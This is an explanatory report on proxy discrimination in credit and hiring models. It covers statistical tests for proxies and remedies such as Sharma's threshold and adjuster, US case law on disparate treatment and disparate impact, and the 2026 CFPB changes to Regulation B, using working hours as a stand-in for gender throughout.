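Here X is the component's result and Z is the protected attribute. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The score is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. It has to account for both directions because a postcode may reveal race even though race does not reveal a postcode. The test therefore flags a component that sorts postcodes into white and Black areas, but not every component that uses a postcode. Influence is the chance that a decision changes when we replace the component's result for one randomly chosen person with its result for another.

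In a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset without gender, the top question, about household role, was strongly associated with gender and strongly influenced the tree's predictions. A repair program that replaces parts of a model with constants kept that question but simplified a later one about education, so household role mattered much less.

One way to test for proxies is to look inside the model, because definitions based only on inputs and outputs provably cannot satisfy four reasonable requirements at once. One requirement is that replacing a gender entry with a perfect predictor of gender should not change the verdict. A proxy's effect can also cancel out before it reaches the output. But looking inside the model requires access to its code, and an owner who wants to evade the test can rewrite the code. The method can also miss many weak proxies that add up to a strong one.

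Prince and Schwarcz instead count a neutral practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes at least partly from its connection with that group. An auditor can check this by retraining the model with the protected attribute included, as the developers did at the two lenders. If the model then relies less on hours, hours were partly standing in for gender. Tschantz points out that this check can mislead when two features carry the same information, because some training methods divide the weight equally between them, which makes each look like a proxy for the other.

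Other definitions depend on intention. In the United States, "proxy discrimination" historically referred to deliberate acts such as redlining, in which companies denied services to neighbourhoods because of their residents' race. Tschantz finds that authors now mostly treat intention as making proxy discrimination worse and do not require it.

| What makes working hours a proxy for gender | Lender A | Lender B |
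|---|---|---|
| They correlate with gender | Yes | Yes |
| Gender influences them, and they change the prediction | Yes, if gender affects hours | Yes, if gender affects hours |
| A component of the model tracks gender and affects decisions | Same answer as Lender B | Same answer as Lender A |
| They are useful because they reveal gender | No | Yes |
| The lender chose them in order to treat women worse | Only if it did | Only if it did |

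Tschantz does not choose one definition. He thinks "proxy discrimination" covers a cluster of related concerns, and that a general ban on it would either have to be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification. But Prince and Schwarcz's definition has a clear advantage for the hours column, because it distinguishes a lender that cares about income from one whose model uses the column as a substitute for gender, without considering either lender's motives.

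### A threshold for the most revealing value

Lenders often do something much simpler. In interviews that Sharma cites, lending staff described keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables" and said that regulators had given them no concrete measure. Sharma, who works for Upstart, a company that runs a lending marketplace, proposes one. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

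The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten bands with equal numbers of people, and finds the region where the protected group's share is highest. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's base rate and B is the Bayes factor the lender chooses. For a group that makes up 20% of the population and a Bayes factor of 19, T = 3.8 ÷ (0.8 + 3.8), or about 0.83. The test flags any feature with a region where at least 83% of people belong to the group.

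Women hold 48% of wage and salary jobs nationally, so the same factor gives a threshold of about 95% for women and 95.5% for men. Weekly hours pass easily because no band is more than 66% female. Occupation narrowly fails because men hold 96% of construction and extraction jobs, which is above the threshold for men.

Sharma uses the highest share because averages can hide a small group whose protected attribute a feature predicts well. Mutual information is a common measure of how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the attribute, averaged over everyone. In one of Sharma's simulations, 1% of people had a certain value, and at the strongest setting 92% of them belonged to the protected group. Mutual information was 0.014, because the feature revealed almost nothing about the other 99%. In another, the most predictive values were in the middle of a numerical scale. The highest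 share was 91%, but the ordinary correlation was 0.02.

In the real-world Adult dataset, being born in the United States had higher mutual information with being Asian or a Pacific Islander than being born in China, India or Vietnam did. The test flagged those three countries instead.

But looking for extremes can also produce false alarms. If each region contained one person, some region would always be 100% female. In the Adult dataset, all 23 people from Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but Weerts and colleagues consider 23 people too few to rely on. Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval, which makes small regions harder to flag.

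The test also requires data on who belongs to which group, and lenders usually have only estimates from methods such as BISG. Suppose the estimates assign actual members a 90% probability of membership and everyone else 10%. A region that is 95% members will then appear to be 86% members (0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10%), and the test may miss it. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but that correction fails for zip codes because BISG uses location.

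When a feature fails, the usual remedy is to delete it, which makes the model less accurate. Sharma's alternative is an adjuster, a second model that changes the feature so that it reveals less about the protected attribute. For example, a long credit history can reveal that someone is old. A lender could make a crude adjustment by hand, capping the length at a certain number of years so that the longest histories no longer stand out. The adjuster instead learns a correction for each person from their other features and adds it to the original value. It is trained to reduce the highest group share while keeping the corrections small. It needs the protected attribute for training but not for later decisions.

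In simulations, the adjuster cut the highest group share by 35% to 72%, and every feature that had failed the test then passed. For strongly predictive features, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Sharma also tried the adjuster on California census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000. People of "some other race" made up 11.7% of the sample but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Removing education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887, and one version of the adjuster avoided 51% to 89% of that loss, depending on how strongly it corrected.

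Education failed the test there only because Sharma had set the factor at 3. With a factor of 19, the threshold would have been about 72%, and education would have passed comfortably. The method applies one standard to every group, but the lender has to choose that standard. The method also measures only capacity, and only one feature at a time. Sharma acknowledges that features that pass individually may reveal race together.

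### Models that use gender only in training

Other methods also use a protected attribute in training and withhold it when the model makes decisions. Lipton and colleagues call them disparate learning processes. Developers use them to make outcomes more equal without treating anyone differently by gender. But a model that must approve more women without being given anyone's gender has to favour people whose other data resemble women's.

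Lipton and colleagues tested this on 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring but was greater among women. They then applied an existing method for equalising hiring rates. The method nearly equalised them, but it did so by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, because their hair was short. Some long-haired men with too little experience got jobs.

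An employer has no good reason to record hair length, so the researchers repeated the experiment with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The remaining features predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.59, about as poorly as working hours do on their own. Even so, the fairness method switched 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other features were typical of men.

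Five is a small number and the bias was artificial, but the same thing should happen wherever a method has to guess who belongs to the group it is meant to help. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how this could affect admissions. The method would favour applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. This would put women at a disadvantage for choosing a field dominated by men, which could discourage others from following them.

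Sharma's adjuster may carry a similar risk, because it corrects a person's value according to their other features. Sharma reports the adjuster's effects on group shares and accuracy, but not on individual members of the protected group.

Lipton and colleagues propose using gender openly instead, with separate cut-offs for men and women. They prove that no method that ignores gender when making decisions can be more accurate at the same approval rates for each group. Separate cut-offs also preserve the order within each group, so a better-qualified woman never loses out to a less qualified woman. In the admissions data, the fairness method could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate cut-offs brought the rates close to equal and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. But they explicitly treat people differently by gender, and their legality is disputed.

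### Where does a proxy end and a legitimate factor begin?

Credit scores are the standard problem case. They differ clearly between racial groups, but Sharma reports that the industry does not regard them as a disparate treatment risk. Sharma suggests setting the threshold by reference to how much evidence about race accepted features carry. That is practical, but a test designed to pass credit scores cannot be used to decide whether they should pass.

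*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that no technical test can determine which inputs count as proxies for race. Nearly every input correlates with race, and programmers who remove zip codes often keep other features that correlate just as strongly. Courts have also been inconsistent. The US Supreme Court held that Hawaii had used ancestry as a proxy for race when it let only descendants of the islands' inhabitants in 1778 vote for the trustees of a state agency. The Court did not require the overlap with race to be perfect. Yet Justice Clarence Thomas later described laws to help freed slaves as race-neutral, reasoning that not all Black Americans had been slaves. Other courts have refused to treat hairstyles closely associated with Black people as proxies.

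Datta and colleagues accept that deciding which proxies are acceptable takes judgement, so their program finds the proxies and leaves that decision to a person. In a Japanese credit dataset, the program found that being jobless was associated with gender, and they suggest that a lender could justify using joblessness anyway. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes that lawmakers develop caps on proxy power over time, as courts and developers learn more about what can be inferred from particular variables. Both approaches make the decision explicit without offering a principle for making it.

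Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, a credit score is a legitimate factor to the extent that it predicts repayment among people of the same race, and a proxy to the extent that it predicts repayment only by indicating race. Sharma objects that the same feature can then be a proxy in one model and not in another, depending on what each model predicts. The example of a genetic test for sickle cell suggests that the answer should depend on this. The test is not a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict anaemia, but it could be one if a lender used it to predict default.

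*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* questions whether race can be separated from the features that correlate with it. American courts once used ancestry, birthplace and religion to decide what race a person was, so there may be no pure "race" left after removing them. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to have built a race-blind model. It matters less for measuring how much a lender's model gains from a feature because of its association with the race that applicants report. That can be measured if someone has asked applicants their race.

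## Does using a correlated feature count as disparate treatment in the United States?

Using a correlated feature usually does not count as disparate treatment. American courts look mainly at why someone chose a criterion, and much less at how well it predicts sex or race. An employer that ranks staff by weekly hours because it wants more work done has not committed disparate treatment, even if it knows the ranking will favour men, but it has if it chose that criterion to hold women back. This approach gives clear answers when a person chose the criterion, but not when a statistical model has come to rely on gender without anyone noticing.

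Several of the leading cases apply the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which restricts governments. Private employers and lenders are instead subject to statutes, mainly Title VII and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but courts define intentional discrimination in much the same way under the clause and these statutes.

### The reason behind the criterion

Massachusetts once ranked every qualifying veteran who applied for a civil service job above all non-veterans, regardless of exam scores. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, a state employee with high scores, repeatedly lost jobs to male veterans who had scored lower. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the preference. It accepted that the legislators could foresee the effect on women, but held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because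 of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

Two facts helped Massachusetts. The preference was obviously meant to reward military service, an aim unrelated to sex, and many men were not veterans either, so it held back both men and women. The Court also warned that if no neutral reason could plausibly explain such an effect, the effect itself would show that the law was not really neutral.

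In Hernandez v. New York (1991), a prosecutor removed Latino jurors who spoke Spanish from a trial with Spanish-speaking witnesses, saying that their answers and manner made him doubt they would accept the official interpreter's version of the testimony. Four justices agreed that this criterion might remove a disproportionate number of Latinos but still held it race-neutral. Justice O'Connor went further in a passage quoted in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026). She wrote that a reason for removing a juror raises no constitutional problem, "no matter how closely tied or significantly correlated to race" it is, unless the decision is based on race.

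The prosecutor had relied on what the jurors said and how they behaved, so the Court did not have to decide whether he could have removed people simply for speaking Spanish. But the four justices thought that in some communities a language might have to count as a surrogate for race, as skin colour does.

The case closest to the hours column is Hazen Paper v. Biggins (1993). Hazen Paper dismissed Walter Biggins at 62, a few weeks before his pension rights would have vested after ten years of service, and he sued for age discrimination. The Supreme Court held that age and years of service are distinct, although they usually rise together, so an employer can act on one and ignore the other. For example, a worker under 40 who has spent a whole career at one firm has more years of service than a 60-year-old who joined last year. Dismissing someone to avoid paying a pension broke a different federal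 law, but it was not in itself age discrimination.

The Court then described another employer, which picks out staff with a certain pension status because it assumes they are older. Such an employer, it wrote, "may suppose a correlation between the two factors and act accordingly". The Court did not decide whether this would be age discrimination, but it expressly left that possibility open. The employer that uses short hours to pick out women does almost exactly the same thing.

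### Accuracy is no defence

In City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a defence that a lender might also raise, that the correlation it relies on is real. The department made female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than men on the same wage, because women live longer on average and so draw more from it. Nobody disputed the mortality tables, but many women die earlier than the average man, and those women had paid more without drawing a longer pension. The Court held that Title VII protects individuals, and that even a true generalisation about women does not justify treating a woman worse when it does not fit her.

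The department also argued that it based its charges on longevity rather than sex. The Court rejected this argument because the department had used only sex to predict how long anyone would live.

Manhart bars employers from treating an employee less favourably because women as a group do worse on some measure. But the employer in that case knew each employee's sex. Someone who knows only people's working hours needs two generalisations to reach the same result: that people who work short hours are more often women, and that women repay less often. Manhart forbids acting on the second in employment, and the credit statute's ban on sex discrimination suggests the same rule for lending. The Court did not have to decide whether a model that predicts repayment directly from hours acts on the generalisation about women's repayment.

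### Criteria that courts have treated as the attribute itself

Courts sometimes treat a nominally neutral criterion as race, age or disability itself. In Rice v. Cayetano (2000), the Hawaiian voting case, the Supreme Court treated ancestry as race even though the state's definition left out some people of the same race. The Court had unusually good evidence of purpose, because a state legislative committee had replaced "races" with "peoples" in the definition and recorded that the change was only technical.

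The best-known illustration comes from McWright v. Alexander (1992), in which a disabled federal employee sued after being refused child-care leave following an adoption. The federal appeals court in Chicago said that an employer may not use a technically neutral classification to evade the ban on intentional discrimination. It gave the example of an employer who refuses to hire people with grey hair. A few young people have grey hair, but the court said the "fit" between grey hair and age is close enough that the refusal would be age discrimination.

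The federal appeals court for the western states addressed proxy discrimination in Pacific Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach (2013). The city's new zoning code kept most group homes out of residential districts. It did not single out homes for people recovering from addiction, whom federal law protects as disabled, but there was evidence that the city wanted to remove those homes. The court let the case proceed, holding that the city could not protect itself by restricting some other homes as well. In a footnote, it described proxy discrimination as using criteria "so closely associated with the disfavored group" that using them is in effect open discrimination against the group.

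The same court returned to the footnote in Schmitt v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan (2020), about a health insurer that covered cochlear implants but almost no other treatment for hearing loss. The exclusion also applied to the many people with some hearing loss who are not legally disabled. The court said that this did not settle whether the exclusion was discriminatory. It asked whether the exclusion matched disability closely enough to make an inference of discrimination plausible, and found that the complaint had not shown this.

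Courts therefore treat a close fit in two ways. In *Schmitt*, it is evidence of a hidden purpose. The *Pacific Shores* footnote can support a stronger reading, in which a close enough fit makes the criterion equivalent to the attribute, whatever anyone intended. The difference matters a great deal for a model, which may rely on a closely correlated feature that nobody deliberately chose. It matters little when an employer refuses to hire grey-haired people, because it is hard to think of a reason other than age.

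### How close does the fit have to be?

No court has set a percentage, but the cases suggest some limits.

| Criterion | How closely it tracked the group | Did the Supreme Court or an appeals court treat it as the attribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran status (*Feeney*) | Over 98% of veterans were men, but many men were not veterans | No |
| Doubts about Spanish-speaking jurors (*Hernandez*) | Likely to remove more Latinos than others | No |
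| Years of service (*Hazen Paper*) | Rises with age, with many exceptions | Not in itself |
| Pregnancy (*General Electric v. Gilbert*, 1976) | Every pregnant employee was a woman, but most women were not pregnant | No, until Congress changed the law in 1978 |
| Hawaiian ancestry (*Rice*) | Left out some people of the same race | Yes |
| Grey hair (*McWright*, hypothetical) | A few young people have it | Yes |

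The veterans' preference and the pregnancy exclusion tracked sex at least as closely as grey hair tracks age, yet the Supreme Court let both stand. Unlike the use of grey hair as a criterion, each had another plausible reason behind it. A state may want to reward soldiers, and the Court accepted that an insurer may want to limit what it covers. The Court made the same point with a religious example in Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic (1993), which *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* quotes: "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." Courts can presume a discriminatory purpose in that case because it is so hard to think of another reason to tax yarmulkes.

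When there is direct evidence of a discriminatory purpose, the feature doesn't have to correlate closely with the protected trait. Newport Beach lost its argument even though its rules also covered other homes. Similarly, if an employer wrote "this will keep the women out" in a memo about a rule, that would matter far more than how many women the rule actually excluded.

On this scale, weekly hours are a poor proxy for gender, since no band of hours is more than 66% female. Even construction and extraction, the occupational group with the most uneven gender split, has a slightly smaller share of men than the veterans in *Feeney* did. Employers and lenders also have ordinary reasons to consider hours. A claimant who can show only that hours correlate with gender will lose a disparate treatment case.

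The industry's statistical tests measure how strongly a feature correlates with gender or race, not why an employer chose it. Sharma's test, with a Bayes factor of 19, would have flagged veteran status, which the Supreme Court allowed. But it would pass working hours even if an employer had chosen that feature because it disliked hiring women.

### Neutral criteria chosen for their racial effect

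Most recent lawsuits over purpose have been brought by people who object to efforts to help Black and Hispanic applicants. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court ended the open use of race in university admissions. Colleges may still consider how race has affected an applicant's life, for instance if she has overcome discrimination. But the Court warned them against using this to bring back the old system, and repeated a line from 1867: "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

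The Court did not explain how to tell an indirect use of race from a neutral criterion that happens to have a racial effect. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, the law professor Frank Fagan considers a college that learns that high test scores combined with many hours of volunteering are common among East Asian applicants. The college breaks the law if it marks that combination down in order to admit fewer East Asian applicants, but it may be acting lawfully if it does so for another reason. Fagan points out that applying this rule is mostly a question of evidence, and he asks how anyone could claim innocence when a variable correlates strongly with race and does little to serve any lawful goal.

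The fullest test of such a policy so far is Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board. In 2020, Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam. It reserved places for the best students at each middle school in the area and gave extra credit for circumstances such as poverty or learning English as a second language. Application readers did not know applicants' race. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A group of parents sued, arguing that the school board had wanted this result.

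The federal appeals court for the region ruled for the board in 2023. It found no proof that the board meant to harm Asian American applicants. It also found no harm of the relevant kind, since these applicants made up about 49% of the pool and received about 54% of the offers, a higher success rate than applicants overall. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, over the objection of Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas. According to Banks and colleagues, Alito's view is that a neutral admissions policy can be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change a school's racial composition.

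A decision not to hear a case sets no precedent, so the appeals court's ruling stands in its own region and the question is open elsewhere. An employer that uses hours to exclude women would be discriminating under either approach. It intends to exclude them, and women would do worse than men under its rule, which is the comparison the appeals court made. Alito's approach would also cover someone who picks a weak proxy to change the composition of a group, even if the group that loses does well overall. It would also apply to a lender that removed the hours column only because it wanted to approve more women.

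In Louisiana v. Callais (April 2026), a case about the racial make-up of voting districts, the Supreme Court told lower courts to focus on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination, although Congress had written a test based on results into the statute. The decision does not change employment or lending law, but Banks and colleagues think its reasoning could spread to those areas.

### What the federal government now counts as a proxy

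Two documents set out the present administration's position, and they do not quite agree. The Office of the Attorney General's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) is a memorandum to all federal agencies, dated 29 July 2025. It is mostly about diversity programmes. Its section on "unlawful proxies" concerns organisations that intentionally use neutral criteria as substitutes for race or sex, and it lists two circumstances that make such criteria legally problematic. Either will do:

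- the organisation selected the criteria "because they correlate with" a protected characteristic, or because they replicate it or can replace it;
- the organisation adopted them with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people because of the characteristic.

The examples include a university that asks job applicants about their "lived experience" to judge their ethnicity, and an organisation that recruits in certain areas mainly because of who lives there. All of the examples are about helping minorities or women, but the wording isn't limited to that. An employer that picked short hours as a criterion because they correlate with being a woman would fit it exactly.

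The first circumstance is broader than the second. An employer might select a criterion because it correlates with sex, wanting only better predictions and not to favour or harm either sex. Under the memorandum, that criterion could still be an unlawful proxy. But the memorandum's executive summary mentions only criteria "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of protected characteristics.

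The narrower version became a rule in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the April credit rule, which took effect on 21 July. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The amended section 1002.6(a) lets a lender consider any information it obtains, as long as it does not use the information to discriminate. The exception for proxies, in the new official comment, requires both that neutral criteria function as proxies for protected characteristics and that someone "designed or applied" them with the intention described in the memorandum's summary. The bureau used the summary's phrase almost word for word and left out the memorandum's language about correlation.

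Because of the word "applied," the exception is broader than it may seem. It would cover a lender that adopted the hours column innocently if a later manager kept the column in the model to reduce lending to women.

Some people who commented on the draft warned that intent would be very difficult to prove against automated models, particularly those built with AI. The CFPB replied that neutral policies can still break the law if they are "proxies or pretexts" for discrimination, and that liability for effects alone could burden AI developers and hinder wider lending. Lenders' representatives asked it to declare that statistical imbalances cannot prove disparate treatment by themselves. It refused and left the courts to decide what evidence is enough.

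Another comment in the rule, on credit scoring, allows lenders to use age as a predictor under certain conditions but states that "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." It adds that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid problems of disparate treatment. It associates the risk with systems that combine a score with a loan officer's discretion. The comment does not address scores that act as a proxy for sex, so it offers little support to an applicant who suspects that a model has learned to use her gender.

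Two groups of organisations have sued to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first suit in Washington on 27 May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Lenders must follow the new rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

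Both suits are mainly about liability for effects, so they may have little influence on disparate treatment. If the plaintiffs win, lenders will again face claims over neutral practices that cause unintended harm. Intentional proxies would be unlawful whoever wins. In NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), lawyers for consumers point out that a court could also reject the bureau's reading of the statute in an ordinary case between a borrower and a lender.

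### Fagan's cap on proxy power

Fagan would like the legal test to measure how much a model relies on proxies. He imagines a bank that may not consider marital status but knows whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold. Together these two facts predict default perfectly, each contributing half of the prediction. When marital status is added to the model, both contributions fall to zero, because the two facts had predicted default only by revealing who was divorced. The same check, retraining a model with gender included, distinguished Lender A from Lender B.

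Fagan adds up the contribution of all such variables and calls the sum a model's total proxy power. His basic rule is that if two models are equally accurate, the bank should use the one with less proxy power. In his example, the statistician discovers that military service predicts default just as well and is unrelated to marital status, so the bank should switch. Fagan concedes that such a convenient replacement is unlikely.

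The model with fewer proxies will usually be a little less accurate, and Fagan would cap that loss at a fixed limit, which lawmakers would adjust over time. He argues that small differences in accuracy often come from how it was measured, so courts would waste effort arguing over them case by case. He would leave the search for a better model to the plaintiff, provided she can get the data to test one.

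The proposal would settle the hours column case without an inquiry into anyone's motives. That makes it hard to defend as an account of current law, because *Feeney* and *Hazen Paper* make motive decisive and a cap would apply even to a lender with no discriminatory motive. Fagan relied on the ban on unjustified effects in lending to avoid this problem, but the CFPB has since removed that ban from its rules. Congress or a state legislature could adopt a cap, but a court probably could not create one in a disparate treatment case.

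### Four uses of working hours

| How the decision-maker uses hours | Is it disparate treatment? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| As a measure of output or income | No | Settled |
| As a way to exclude women | Yes | Settled, but often hard to prove |
| To compute a gender score, which then affects the decision | Yes | Nearly settled |
| In a model that has learned the link with gender unnoticed | Probably not | Unsettled |

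An employer promotes people who work long hours because they get more done, and it knows that this favours men. Under *Feeney* and *Hazen Paper*, this is not disparate treatment, since knowledge of the effect is not a discriminatory purpose and hours are distinct from sex. The same applies to Lender A, where hours affect income and income affects repayment. The employer may still face a disparate impact claim.

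Apart from any question of proxies, Regulation B has long forbidden lenders to discount or exclude an applicant's income because it comes from part-time work. Under the official commentary, lenders should judge whether that income is reliable from the applicant's own circumstances, not from statistics about a group. The April rule left this in place. A lender may therefore consider that someone who works 20 hours a week earns less, but it takes a risk if its model lowers her score for the hours themselves. The rule protects part-time workers of either sex, and a claimant doesn't need to prove anything about gender to use it.

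An employer that chooses an hours requirement to exclude women commits disparate treatment under every authority described above. *Hazen Paper* formally left the point open for pension status, but Title VII makes it unlawful for sex to be even "a motivating factor", and here it is the employer's only motive. The employer can't defend itself by showing that 35% of the people who work under 30 hours are men. It has harmed some men as well, just as Newport Beach restricted some homes it wasn't targeting.

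It also makes no difference whether the employer dislikes women or merely believes they are worse workers. In *Manhart*, the department had no ill will towards anyone. Claimants struggle to prove purpose because few employers write their reasons down. Since Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp. (1977), courts have accepted circumstantial evidence of purpose, including the size of the effect, the events leading up to the decision, and departures from the usual procedure. If a department that had never counted hours adopted an hours rule a month after several women applied for promotion, that would suggest a discriminatory purpose.

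Suppose a lender estimates from the hours that an applicant is 65% likely to be a woman, and feeds this explicit gender score into its credit model without ever learning her actual sex. The CFPB's comment on credit scoring rules out sex as a variable, and it is hard to argue that an estimate of sex doesn't count. The lender's uncertainty about her sex is a weak defence. In EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch (2015), a clothing chain rejected a job applicant in a headscarf because it suspected that she wore it for religious reasons. The Supreme Court held that an employer can violate Title VII by acting on an unsubstantiated suspicion if the suspicion is its motive. A good reason for considering sex is not enough either. In United Auto Workers v. Johnson Controls (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs with lead exposure to protect any children they might have, and the Court still called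 this explicit sex discrimination.

A man who works 25 hours will also get a score of 65%, and he loses points because the lender thinks he is probably a woman. His claim is less certain than that of a woman with the same hours, though the lender treated them both the same way, because lower courts have disagreed about whether people can sue when an employer mistakes them for members of a protected group.

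Lender B's developers train a model on working hours and repayment, with no data on gender and no thought of it. Without their noticing, the model learns to give lower scores to applicants who work short hours, only because more of those applicants are women.

Suppose another lender with the same applicants used an explicit gender score. Starting from the 65% chance that someone with short hours is a woman, it would predict the same repayment rate that Lender B's model predicts from hours alone. The two lenders would make the same decision about every applicant, but the one using the gender score would almost certainly have broken the law, while Lender B's method may be lawful.

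The best argument for liability is that a woman who works 25 hours gets a lower score than she would with longer hours only because her hours suggest that she is a woman. An underwriter who reasoned that way would be doing what the Court condemned in *Manhart*. The law doesn't always require him to be aware of it. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), the federal appeals court in Boston held that Title VII covers a manager whose low ratings of a Black employee come from unthinking stereotypes as well as one who is consciously biased. A decision-maker can also discriminate without knowing anyone's sex or race. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court imagined a form with a single box for applicants to tick if they are Black or Catholic. An employer that rejected everyone who ticked it would be discriminating, even if it deliberately avoided learning which they were. Finally,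 if lenders were liable only when they noticed that a feature was standing in for sex or race, they would have a reason not to check.

The best argument against liability is that nobody at Lender B did anything because of sex. Under *Feeney*, even full knowledge of the effect would not be enough, and the developers knew less than the Massachusetts legislators. The manager at Kodak could see the employee's race, and the imaginary form has a box explicitly for race, but the model receives only hours and gives a man and a woman with the same hours the same score. Banks and colleagues expect courts to accept this argument. They think a system that recreates race from other data would probably not count as classifying people by race, because the Supreme Court defines classification so formally. They also think a complex model offers little evidence of anyone's intent. They regard this as a serious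 gap and want a stronger disparate impact doctrine to fill it. In Mobley v. Workday, the best-known suit over hiring software, the claim that a federal court allowed to go forward is also about disparate impact.

Under existing case law, Lender B would probably win. Its critics describe more accurately what the model does, but they need a court to find discrimination "because of sex" where no person had sex in mind, and the CFPB's comment now weighs against that finding for credit. The Attorney General's memorandum does not help them much either, because the training procedure kept hours as a feature for their correlation with repayment and had no information about their correlation with sex.

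Lender B's position gets much worse if it checks whether hours is standing in for gender. Suppose its compliance team adds gender to the data, retrains the model and sees the weight on hours fall to zero. If the lender keeps the original model, it can say it does so because the model is accurate, in spite of the effect on women. But it now knows that this accuracy comes entirely from the correlation between hours and sex. Massachusetts could cite military service as a separate reason for its preference, but Lender B has no such reason. It is now in the position of the employer described in *Hazen Paper*, which supposes a correlation and acts on it. A lender whose hours column is useful partly because of income and partly because of gender would have a stronger defense, though no court has decided how much of each would be enough.

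The Attorney General's memorandum advises organisations to evaluate rigorously whether their neutral criteria are proxies before using them, and to document what they find. The advice is not binding. A lender that follows it may create the best evidence against itself, when it could otherwise keep saying it did not know its criteria were proxies.

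## What other US discrimination law applies when nobody intended it?

Disparate impact law can still apply, because liability depends on how a practice affects a group, not on why anyone adopted it. An employer whose model has learned to use working hours as a stand-in for gender can lose a case even if nobody there noticed. Employees and job applicants can bring these claims under Title VII, and tenants, home buyers and mortgage applicants can bring them under the Fair Housing Act. But federal agencies have been withdrawing from disparate impact enforcement since 2025, leaving more of it to private lawsuits and the states.

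### Testing a working-hours rule

Suppose an employer considers staff for promotion only if they usually work at least 49 hours a week. Of the 200 women and 200 men who want to be promoted, 30 women and 80 men meet the requirement.

The claimant must first show a disparity and trace it to a particular practice. The rule lets through 15% of the women and 40% of the men, so the women's rate is 37.5% of the men's. Under a rule of thumb in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978), a rate below four fifths of the most successful group's is generally evidence of adverse impact. The gap of 25 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about 5.6 standard errors, and courts have often accepted two or three as sufficient.

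The employer must then show that the rule is job related and consistent with business necessity. It might produce records showing that people who worked long hours before promotion became better managers.

Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Suppose that judging staff by the work they complete would let through 32% of the women and 38% of the men, and pick equally good managers. The women's rate would be 84% of the men's, and an employer that insisted on the hours rule anyway would lose.

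The result depends heavily on where the employer sets the cut-off. In the national figures, 5.6% of women and 12.0% of men work 49 hours or more, so women would meet a 49-hour minimum at 47% of the men's rate. A rule that excluded only people who work under 30 hours would admit 84.5% of women and 92.1% of men, a ratio of 92%. That is well above the 80% required by the four-fifths rule of thumb, although the rule excludes women at almost twice the rate of men. In a large workforce the gap would still be statistically significant, so a claimant might succeed anyway.

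A model makes the comparison harder because it can treat groups unequally in several ways. Banks and colleagues point out that the comparison could be of how often the model selects people in each group, how often it makes mistakes about them, or whether the same score means the same thing for both groups. A model that does well on one measure typically fails another, and there is little legal guidance on which matters.

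Employers can usually defend a model most easily on justification, because developers build it to predict something the employer cares about. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can justify a selection procedure with evidence that it predicts important parts of the job or correlates significantly with them. This creates a problem for claims about proxies, since an employer's version of Lender B's model might predict performance ratings only because hours reveal gender, and the correlation would still be real.

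The claimant would then need an alternative, such as a direct measure of whatever makes gender predictive, but there may not be one that works as well. Banks and colleagues warn that when groups differ in the outcome being predicted, an accurate model will produce disparities, and reducing them may make the model less accurate. A proxy can therefore be lawful even though disparate impact claims don't require proof of motive.

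### Where the claim survives

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact claims under Title VII in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). It made them harder to prove in Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), and Congress responded in 1991 by writing disparate impact into the statute. The Fair Housing Act has no such provision, but in Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Act's ban on making housing unavailable because of race, sex and other protected attributes.

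| Area | Basis for liability without intent | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment: race, sex, religion, national origin | Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Private claims continue, but the Justice Department wants a much narrower test |
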